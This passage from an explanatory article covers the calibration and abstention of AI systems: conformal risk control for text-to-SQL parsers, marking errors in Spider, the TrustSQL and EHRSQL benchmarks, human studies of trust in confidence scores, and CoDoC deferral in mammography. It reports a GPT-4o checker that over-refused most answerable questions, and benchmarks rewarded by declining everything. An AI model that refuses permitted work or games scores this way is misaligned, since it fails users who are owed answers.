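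If the parser gives $w$ wrong answers at a threshold, the condition is $(w+1)/(n+1) \le \alpha$. With $n = 254$ marked questions and $\alpha = 0.10$, it allows up to 24 wrong answers. With eight questions, it allows no answers at all, because even zero wrong answers gives 1/9, which is more than 0.10.

The guarantee is

$$E\bigl[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\bigr] \le \alpha,$$

so the chance that the next question gets a wrong answer is at most $\alpha$. This is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new questions, and an unlucky set can give a higher rate. The method assumes that the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Random draws from one stream of questions meet this condition. Last year's questions may not, if users now ask about other things. The method assumes nothing about the score.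 A poor score makes the system decline more often, but the guarantee still holds.

In the proof, we first suppose that we can mark the new question too, and we choose the lowest threshold with an average loss of at most $\alpha$ over all $n+1$ questions. By exchangeability, the new question is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss is at most $\alpha$. In practice we don't know its loss, so we use the worst value, 1, in the formula. This can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold can never turn a loss of 0 into a loss of 1, so the expected loss is still at most $\alpha$.

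The guarantee bounds wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines, but not as a share of the answers users see. If a system with a 10% guarantee gets 1,000 questions, answers 200 and gets 100 of those wrong, it meets the guarantee even though half its answers are wrong. Dividing the guaranteed rate by the coverage (the share of questions answered) gives a bound on the selective risk (the error rate among those answers). Users therefore need the coverage as well as the guaranteed rate to judge whether to believe an answer.

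The same method can't bound selective risk instead, because selective risk sometimes rises with the threshold. If the highest-scoring answer is wrong, the strictest threshold keeps only that answer, so the error rate is 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when a loss can rise with the threshold, the guarantee can fail by almost any amount. Other methods do bound selective risk, but their bounds can be hard to satisfy. Richardson computed such a bound for the BIRD queries, and it allowed answers only at the loosest target.

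### How one database can hide an error

The guarantee also assumes that the marking is correct. For SQL, the marks usually come from execution accuracy on one database. Take a small flight table:

| flno | origin | price |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Los Angeles | 180 |
| 47 | Los Angeles | 240 |
| 63 | Chicago | 310 |

A user asks which flights from Los Angeles cost less than $300. Two parsers write:

```
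SELECT flno FROM flight
WHERE origin = "Los Angeles" AND price < 300

SELECT flno FROM flight
WHERE origin = "Los Angeles"
```

The second query ignores the price, but both queries return flights 12 and 47 because this table happens to have no expensive flights from Los Angeles. Adding a $420 flight from Los Angeles would expose the mistake.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, found many such coincidences in Spider. They collected 688 pairs of different questions about the same database whose reference queries returned the same result. When they ran each pair's queries on a test suite of extra databases, only 3 pairs still matched on all of them. They also made small changes to reference queries, such as dropping a condition. Of the 832 changes that altered the result on some database in the suite, 7% left the result on the original database unchanged.

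### A 10% guarantee with 20% wrong answers

Liu and colleagues then measured how these marking errors affect conformal risk control. They tested four models specialized in SQL on the 508 questions of Spider-Realistic, a reworded part of Spider. Each model wrote 50 queries per question. The researchers ran the queries, grouped those with the same result and answered from the largest group, using self-consistency as the confidence score. For each of 200 random splits, they set the threshold on half the questions, with $\alpha$ at 10%, and counted wrong answers on the other half.

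Coincidental matches could do harm here both by making wrong answers count as right and by putting queries with different meanings into one group, which raises confidence. The table gives wrong answers as a share of all questions under three marking methods. In each case, the researchers had set the threshold using the original database.

| Model | Original database | Test suite | SQL experts |
|---|---|---|---|
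| XiYanSQL-QwenCoder-32B | 9.8% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Kwai-AutoSQL-32B | 9.8% | 20.0% | 17.2% |
| Kwai-AutoSQL-14B | 10.0% | 18.1% | not judged |
| OmniSQL-32B | 9.5% | 19.0% | not judged |

By the marking used for calibration, all four models stayed within the promised error rate. Two SQL experts then judged 1,028 distinct answers from two of the models, without seeing the scores, the reference queries or the automatic marks. They had to run each query, and they agreed on whether the answer was right in 97.9% of cases. By their judgement, the two models answered 20.0% and 17.2% of questions wrongly, about twice the promised rate. Both models answered more than 90% of the questions, so the error rates among their answers were only slightly higher.

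The theorem had not failed. It bounds the rate of answers that the chosen marking method calls wrong, and that method missed many errors.

Stricter marking didn't solve the problem, because the test suite accepted some wrong answers and rejected some right ones. The experts called 17.7% of XiYan's accepted answers wrong and 15.1% of Kwai-32B's. They called only 36.8% of XiYan's rejected answers wrong and 36.3% of Kwai-32B's. The suite therefore understated XiYan's rate of wrong answers by 7 points and overstated Kwai-32B's by 3.

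Some of these disagreements come from errors in the reference queries. One question asks for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searches for "timmothy" and "ward" in lower case and returns an empty table, so a model that finds the number is marked wrong. Another reference query sorts cars by fuel economy, but the figures are stored as text, so it sorts them alphabetically and returns the wrong car. Liu and colleagues estimate from a separate expert audit that 17.5% of the questions have a faulty reference query, with a margin of about 5 points either way.

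Using the test suite for both grouping and calibration lowered the suite's measured rate of wrong answers to between 9.4% and 10.1%. The share of questions the models answered also fell, by 5 to 17 percentage points. The rate measured by the experts fell by only 1.4 to 4.6 points, which would still leave both models above 10%.

A different confidence score didn't help either. With five other scores, the rate was still about 3 to 10 points higher under the suite's marking than under the original database's. Two of those scores used only token probabilities, so the problem doesn't depend on grouping queries by their results.

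How the answers are marked also affects which score looks best. All four agreement-based scores had a higher AUROC when the same databases were used to form their groups and to mark the answers. For XiYan, grouping by the test suite seemed to raise AUROC by 8.3 points when the suite was also used for marking, but by the experts' marks the gain was only 1.5 points and could have been chance. For Kwai-32B, the corresponding gains were 9.2 and 7.0 points.

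The expert figures cover two models on one test set, and all four models derive from the Qwen family, so the size of the gap may differ for other models or test sets. A guarantee about a company database would still require people to check at least a sample of the calibration marks, including those for answers that the automatic test accepts.

### Tests that reward declining

Ordinary text-to-SQL tests contain only answerable questions, so they can't show whether a system declines when it should. For *EHRSQL*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2023) collected questions from 222 staff at a Korean university hospital and linked them to two public databases of patient records. Some of the questions can't be answered from the databases. One asks for a patient's next hospital visit, which the records don't contain. Another asks which drug to avoid during a procedure, which requires outside medical knowledge.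 The researchers kept such questions for testing and left them out of the training data.

Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024) added a scoring rule with penalties in *TrustSQL*. A system earns 1 point for a correct query or for declining an unanswerable question, and nothing for declining an answerable one. It loses $c$ points for a wrong query or for any query on an unanswerable question. For answerable questions, this is the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose for a confidence target of $c/(1+c)$, so at $c = 10$ a system should answer only if it is at least 91% sure its query is correct. If the question has a chance $u$ of being unanswerable, declining earns $u$ on average and the threshold rises to $(c+u)/(1+c)$.

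Half the questions in TrustSQL are unanswerable, so a system that declines everything scores 50 whatever the penalty $c$. TrustSQL tested 14 methods on four collections of questions. At $c = 10$, only two of the 56 results were above 50, and neither came from a useful system. One came from a method that answered a single Spider question correctly and declined the rest, scoring 50.1.

The other system, which scored 51.4 on questions about flights, used GPT-3.5 to write the queries and GPT-4o to check both the question and the query. The checks cut the share of answerable flight questions it answered correctly from 81.5% to 9.0%, a far greater loss than Somov and Tutubalina's filters usually caused. The checks could also miss errors. In one example, a user asked for the average attendance capacity of all shows, but the database recorded only attendance, not capacity. The system averaged the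 attendance column and returned 1326.4.

A 2024 competition used the same scoring on hospital questions. *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) reports results for eight teams on 1,167 questions, 20% of them unanswerable. The number of wrong answers each team gave can be calculated from how much its score falls as the penalty rises.

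| Team | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 10 | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research & KAIST | 88.2 | 81.3 | 8 |
| PromptMind | 82.6 | 74.9 | 9 |
| ProbGate | 81.9 | 74.2 | 9 |
| KU-DMIS | 72.1 | 59.2 | 15 |
| AIRI NLP | 68.9 | 44.0 | 29 |
| LTRC-IIITH | 66.8 | 43.7 | 27 |
| Saama Technologies | 53.2 | 36.1 | 20 |
| Project PRIMUS | 14.1 | −713.4 | 849 |
| Declining everything | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

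Seven of the eight teams did better than declining every question, so useful systems are possible at this penalty. PromptMind answered only when three models agreed, and ProbGate used a threshold on token probabilities. The winning team retrained ChatGPT on its own labels for unanswerable questions. The organizers doubt that this method would carry over to live use.

The organizers also set the penalty equal to the number of questions, so that each wrong answer subtracted 100 points. The winner's eight mistakes reduced its score to −711.8, far below the 20 for declining every question. By the formula above, a system should answer with this penalty only if it is more than 99.9% sure. The test is still used, though not always for abstention, and *CBR-to-SQL* (2026) uses it mainly to measure the accuracy of complex queries.

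### Stopping at the choice of tables and columns

A parser can also decline before it writes the query. Many parsers first list the tables and columns they need, and they often make errors at this stage. *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents RTS, a system that monitors this step and stops when a choice looks doubtful.

They trained DeepSeek-7B to write the lists and compared its output with the correct ones. The first token that departs from the correct list is a branching point. The model's token probabilities were close to 1 whether its choices were right or wrong, so a threshold on them would have been useless. But more than 90% of the wrong lists had only one or two branching points, and correcting those made the rest of the list correct.

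RTS therefore uses probes on the model's internal states. Each probe reads one layer and estimates whether the current token is a branching point, with an average AUROC of about 0.97 on BIRD. Conformal prediction, the older method that conformal risk control extends, turns each estimate into a set of possible labels: "branching point", "not a branching point" or both. Each set omits the true label at most 10% of the time. RTS combines the sets from five probes by a form of majority vote. Half or more of these sets omit the true label together at most 20% of the time, so the combined set contains it at least 80% of the time.

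This is an average over all tokens, most of which are not branching points, so it doesn't by itself guarantee that the probes will catch 80% of the mistakes. In the experiments, they caught more than that. The researchers assumed that new questions resemble the training data.

The results for choosing tables on BIRD show what the system gains and loses:

| | Lists right, among those given | Declined, would have been wrong | Declined, would have been right |
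|---|---|---|---|
| Never declining | 79.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Stopping at every suspected branching point | 98.9% | 19.1% | 12.8% |
| Stopping only if a second model also objects | 90.8% | 10.9% | 2.2% |

The last two columns are shares of all questions. Stopping at every suspected mistake removes nearly all the wrong lists, but two of every five refusals are unnecessary. The second model prevents most of the unnecessary refusals but lets more errors through.

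Instead of declining, RTS can ask the user whether a particular table or column is relevant and then continue. With a simulated user who always answered correctly, RTS chose the right tables for 96.9% of questions on BIRD and the right columns for 96.0%, and it asked for help on about a third of questions. Given the resulting lists of tables and columns, DeepSeek-7B wrote correct queries for 64.7% of questions, up from 55.8% for the best earlier method with the same model. Even with perfect lists it reached only 66.2%, so about a third of its queries were still wrong, and checks on the lists can't catch those errors.

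Real users don't always answer correctly. Chen and colleagues gave 100 of the system's questions to ten students without SQL experience and ten with it. RTS chose the right columns for 93.3% of questions when it used the beginners' answers and 95.8% when it used the experienced students' answers. On the hardest questions, the beginners' accuracy in judging columns fell to 89%.

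## What people do with a model's confidence

A confidence score improves a decision only if it separates right answers from wrong ones, the user sees it and interprets it correctly, and whoever takes over a doubtful answer does better than the model. For the company with the text-to-SQL parser, an accurate score of 0.55 doesn't help if the screen shows only the table, the user takes 0.55 to mean "probably fine", or the analyst makes the same mistake as the parser.

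### What readers infer from an explanation

Most chatbots show text without a score, so users have to judge an answer by how it sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information this loses. They had GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPT-4o answer trivia questions, each with a short explanation. Participants read the question and the explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right without seeing the model's own probability.

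| Model | AUROC of the model's probability | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities were a useful signal, but readers did little better than guessing. Readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second round, 179 other participants read explanations of varying length that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Both the wording and the length strongly affected how much participants believed the answer, but longer explanations didn't help them spot errors. AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement of certainty.

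Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's probability. In these, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But participants did not know what to answer instead when they doubted the model, and their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They usually followed the model, and when they overrode it they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

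Developers could train models to match their wording to their confidence, but training on people's preferences tends to make that match worse. A model can also sound sure without saying that it is. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), readers take statements without hedges as confident.

### How people read a percentage

A displayed number avoids the vagueness of words, but people don't simply accept it as stated. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed 150 people rain forecasts and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 people played loan officers and saw the predicted chance that each borrower would repay. Recalibration had cut the ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Participants trusted the recalibrated model no more than the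 original, and their decisions followed both models' predictions about equally closely.

They measured decisions by the correlation between predictions and choices, which may hide some of the benefit. That correlation stays the same if every prediction is 10 points too high and people act on those predictions.

Nizri and colleagues also tried to correct for how people perceive probabilities. Prospect theory, a model of decision-making from behavioural economics, describes the weight that people give to a stated probability $p$ as

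$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.71$, a value fitted to US respondents, people treat a stated 90% as if it were 79% and a stated 10% as if it were 17%. To make someone act as if the chance were 80%, the system would have to display about 91%. Applying this correction to the calibrated scores significantly raised the correlation in both experiments. This shows that people followed the model more closely, but not that they made better decisions. The correction also misleads anyone who reads the number literally.

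Miscalibration harmed decisions in Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. The 126 participants guessed which of three cities a photograph showed, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, and only its average confidence differed between groups.

| AI's average confidence | Suggestions adopted | Gain in participants' accuracy |
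|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

Only 29% of participants with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one identified the miscalibration. In a second experiment, the researchers told 126 new participants how well calibrated the AI was and gave them feedback on practice tasks. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI recognized the fault, but they also lost trust in its predictions and rejected more of its good advice. Their results did not improve significantly, so telling users that a score is miscalibrated is a poor substitute for fixing it.

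Overstated confidence can make people's final decisions more accurate, as it did in a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues that Nizri and colleagues cite. A plausible reason is that it pushes people to follow good advice they would otherwise ignore, though it would also push them to follow bad advice.

### Learning to correct a biased score

With enough feedback, people can mentally recalibrate a model's confidence score. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots, then an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that claim. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. Each colour had the same number of dots, so only the confidence score could help participants judge the claim. The table shows how often they judged correctly.

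| AI's confidence | First 10 trials | Last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers model the learning with a formula much like Platt scaling. If the AI reports confidence $c$, the participant believes it is right with probability $v$, where

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

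Here $b$ is general trust in the AI and $w$ is sensitivity to its confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the surprise $g - v$, where $g$ is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Participants started with an average $b$ of 0.60, so they treated a reported 50% as about 65%. If the AI is then wrong, a learning rate of 0.2 lowers $b$ by 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13, and participants treat the next reported 50% as about 62%.

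The reversed score was much harder to learn, since it requires a negative $w$. By the end, 44% of participants in that group judged at most 60% of cases correctly, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

The experiment's conditions were favorable to its participants. An ideal observer could have judged 97% of cases correctly from the score alone, and participants received feedback after every answer. Someone who gets a wrong but plausible table from a text-to-SQL parser may never discover the error, and so has no feedback to learn from.

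### When the person can't do better

Even a calibrated confidence score that people understand may not improve their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each participant made 40 predictions, each time choosing whether to keep their own or use the model's. Some saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were accurate.

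Without the model's confidence score, participants relied on the model about equally at all levels of confidence. Seeing the score led them to rely on the model more when its confidence was above 80%, but did not significantly change the accuracy of their final predictions.

When a person and a model disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so overriding the model improves accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of the disagreements. Zhang and colleagues' participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. The cases it was unsure about were hard for people too. People already agreed with most of its confident predictions, so the score could change few of their decisions in those cases.

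Some participants knew a person's marital status, which their version of the model did not use, but this made no significant difference either. Charts showing how much each attribute had contributed to a prediction also made no significant difference, though only nine people tested them. Explanations may matter more in other settings. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, confidence alone weakly predicted whether they switched answers, and the effect of confidence depended substantially on the quality of the explanation.

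### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

A person who knows too little to correct the model can still decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that people rarely do so once an AI answer is available. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline. They chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

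The table shows the share of questions that participants declined to answer. In the conditions with money at stake, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and declining cost nothing.

| Experiment | No money: without AI | No money: with AI | Money: without AI | Money: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI, on request | 36% | 6% | | |
| Saved AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% | | |
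| Also asked for confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Payment rule shown at each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, accuracy fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. Average confidence, measured in one experiment, rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. In the fourth experiment, people without AI got 28% of questions right and left 32% unanswered, so they got about 40% wrong. People with AI got about 87% wrong. The advice filled in answers people would have left blank, and it also replaced right answers they would have given on their own.

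Financial incentives helped a little. Participants requested less advice and overrode it more often, and their accuracy with AI rose from 7–11% to 14–17%. They still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

These figures do not show how much harm AI does in ordinary use. Taking a model's answer instead of saying "I don't know" is sensible when the model is usually right, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not test that case. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 often answered all but the hardest of the six questions correctly. The participants also saw no confidence scores, and IBM Think, which interviewed Capraro, points out that the study offers no evidence on whether uncertainty labels would have helped.

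### Deferral in medical imaging

A hospital can use a model's confidence score to choose between the model's reading of an image and a clinician's, instead of just showing the score to a doctor. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system from Google and Google DeepMind that does this with a diagnostic model the hospital cannot alter. CoDoC learns from past cases which scores mark images where the clinician tends to do better than the model. For each case, it needs only the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis.

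The rule balances sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, against specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared. In simplified form, the advantage of deferring a case with score $z$ is

$$A(z) = \lambda f_1(z)\,\bigl[s(z) - a(z)\bigr] + (1-\lambda) f_0(z)\,\bigl[a(z) - u(z)\bigr].$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on sensitivity, and $f_1$ and $f_0$ measure how common the score is among patients with and without cancer. The model's decision $a$ is 1 if it flags the case and 0 otherwise. Among patients with that score, clinicians flag a share $s$ of those with cancer and a share $u$ of those without. CoDoC defers when $A(z)$ is positive.

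Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and clinicians flag 90% of the cancers and 10% of the healthy patients at each score. Suppose also that a score just above the model's cutoff is equally common in both groups ($f_1 = f_0 = 1$). Then $A$ is 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.40, so the clinician decides. At a very high score that is 20 times rarer among healthy patients ($f_1 = 1$, $f_0 = 0.05$), $A$ is −0.05 + 0.0225 = −0.0275, so the model decides. Unlike an ordinary confidence threshold, this comparison includes the clinician's error rate.

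Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, where two radiologists read each image and a third may settle disagreements.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to raise sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to raise specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The last version also cut human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives than standard reading, though the specificities in the table imply about 21%.

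Deferral did not always help. On chest X-rays from Dhaka, CoDoC raised the specificity of three of five commercial tuberculosis systems by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, but did not improve on the two most accurate ones. To test whether a better rule could, the researchers allowed up to ten separate ranges of scores for deferral and fitted the rule directly to the test data. Even with this unfair advantage, there was almost no improvement. Radiologists were less accurate than those two systems overall, and the scores could not be used to identify the cases where the radiologists would have been right.

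All these results come from simulations that combine old scores with old clinical decisions, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the settings as hypothetical. A radiologist who knows that the system forwards only the difficult cases may read them differently.

Who reads first also matters. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared ways of diagnosing acute lung failure from chest X-rays. Accuracy was 86.9% when the AI read first and deferred to the physician if uncertain, and 82.4% when the roles were reversed. The AI alone reached 84.7% and physicians alone 80.8%. The margins of error overlap, so the AI-first approach's lead over the AI alone could be due to chance.

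### Trials and live use

The best evidence from real patients comes from MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. Its rule was more cautious than CoDoC's because a radiologist read every mammogram. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read images with an AI risk score from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

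*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant. Radiologists also used the AI to help interpret images, so it is unclear from this trial how much of the gain came from routing cases by score.

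A rule like this depends on what the scores mean, which a software update can change. The version used in MASAI gives 87.1% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, and a newer version gives 93.5% of them that score. Moving to a new hospital can cause the same problem. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system did well on 115,973 past cases from the UK's National Health Service. When the researchers ran it at 12 live sites, without letting it affect care, the new images differed enough that they had to reset its threshold.

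### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and software that screens job applicants. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and suppliers must state that level and its metrics in the instructions. Article 13 requires enough information for users to interpret the output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it.

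None of these articles requires calibration, or even a confidence score. A declared accuracy of 90% doesn't show whether answers scored 0.99 are right 99% of the time. A badly inflated score might conflict with the duty to make outputs interpretable, but the Act sets no limit on ECE or any similar measure.

Under the 2024 text, these duties were to apply to listed uses such as recruitment from August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

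Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is not legally binding. In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. The principles include attention to how well people and models perform together, clear information for users about a product's limitations, and monitoring after release, but not calibrated scores on individual cases. A hospital that wants such scores would have to ask for them in its contract and test them on its own patients.
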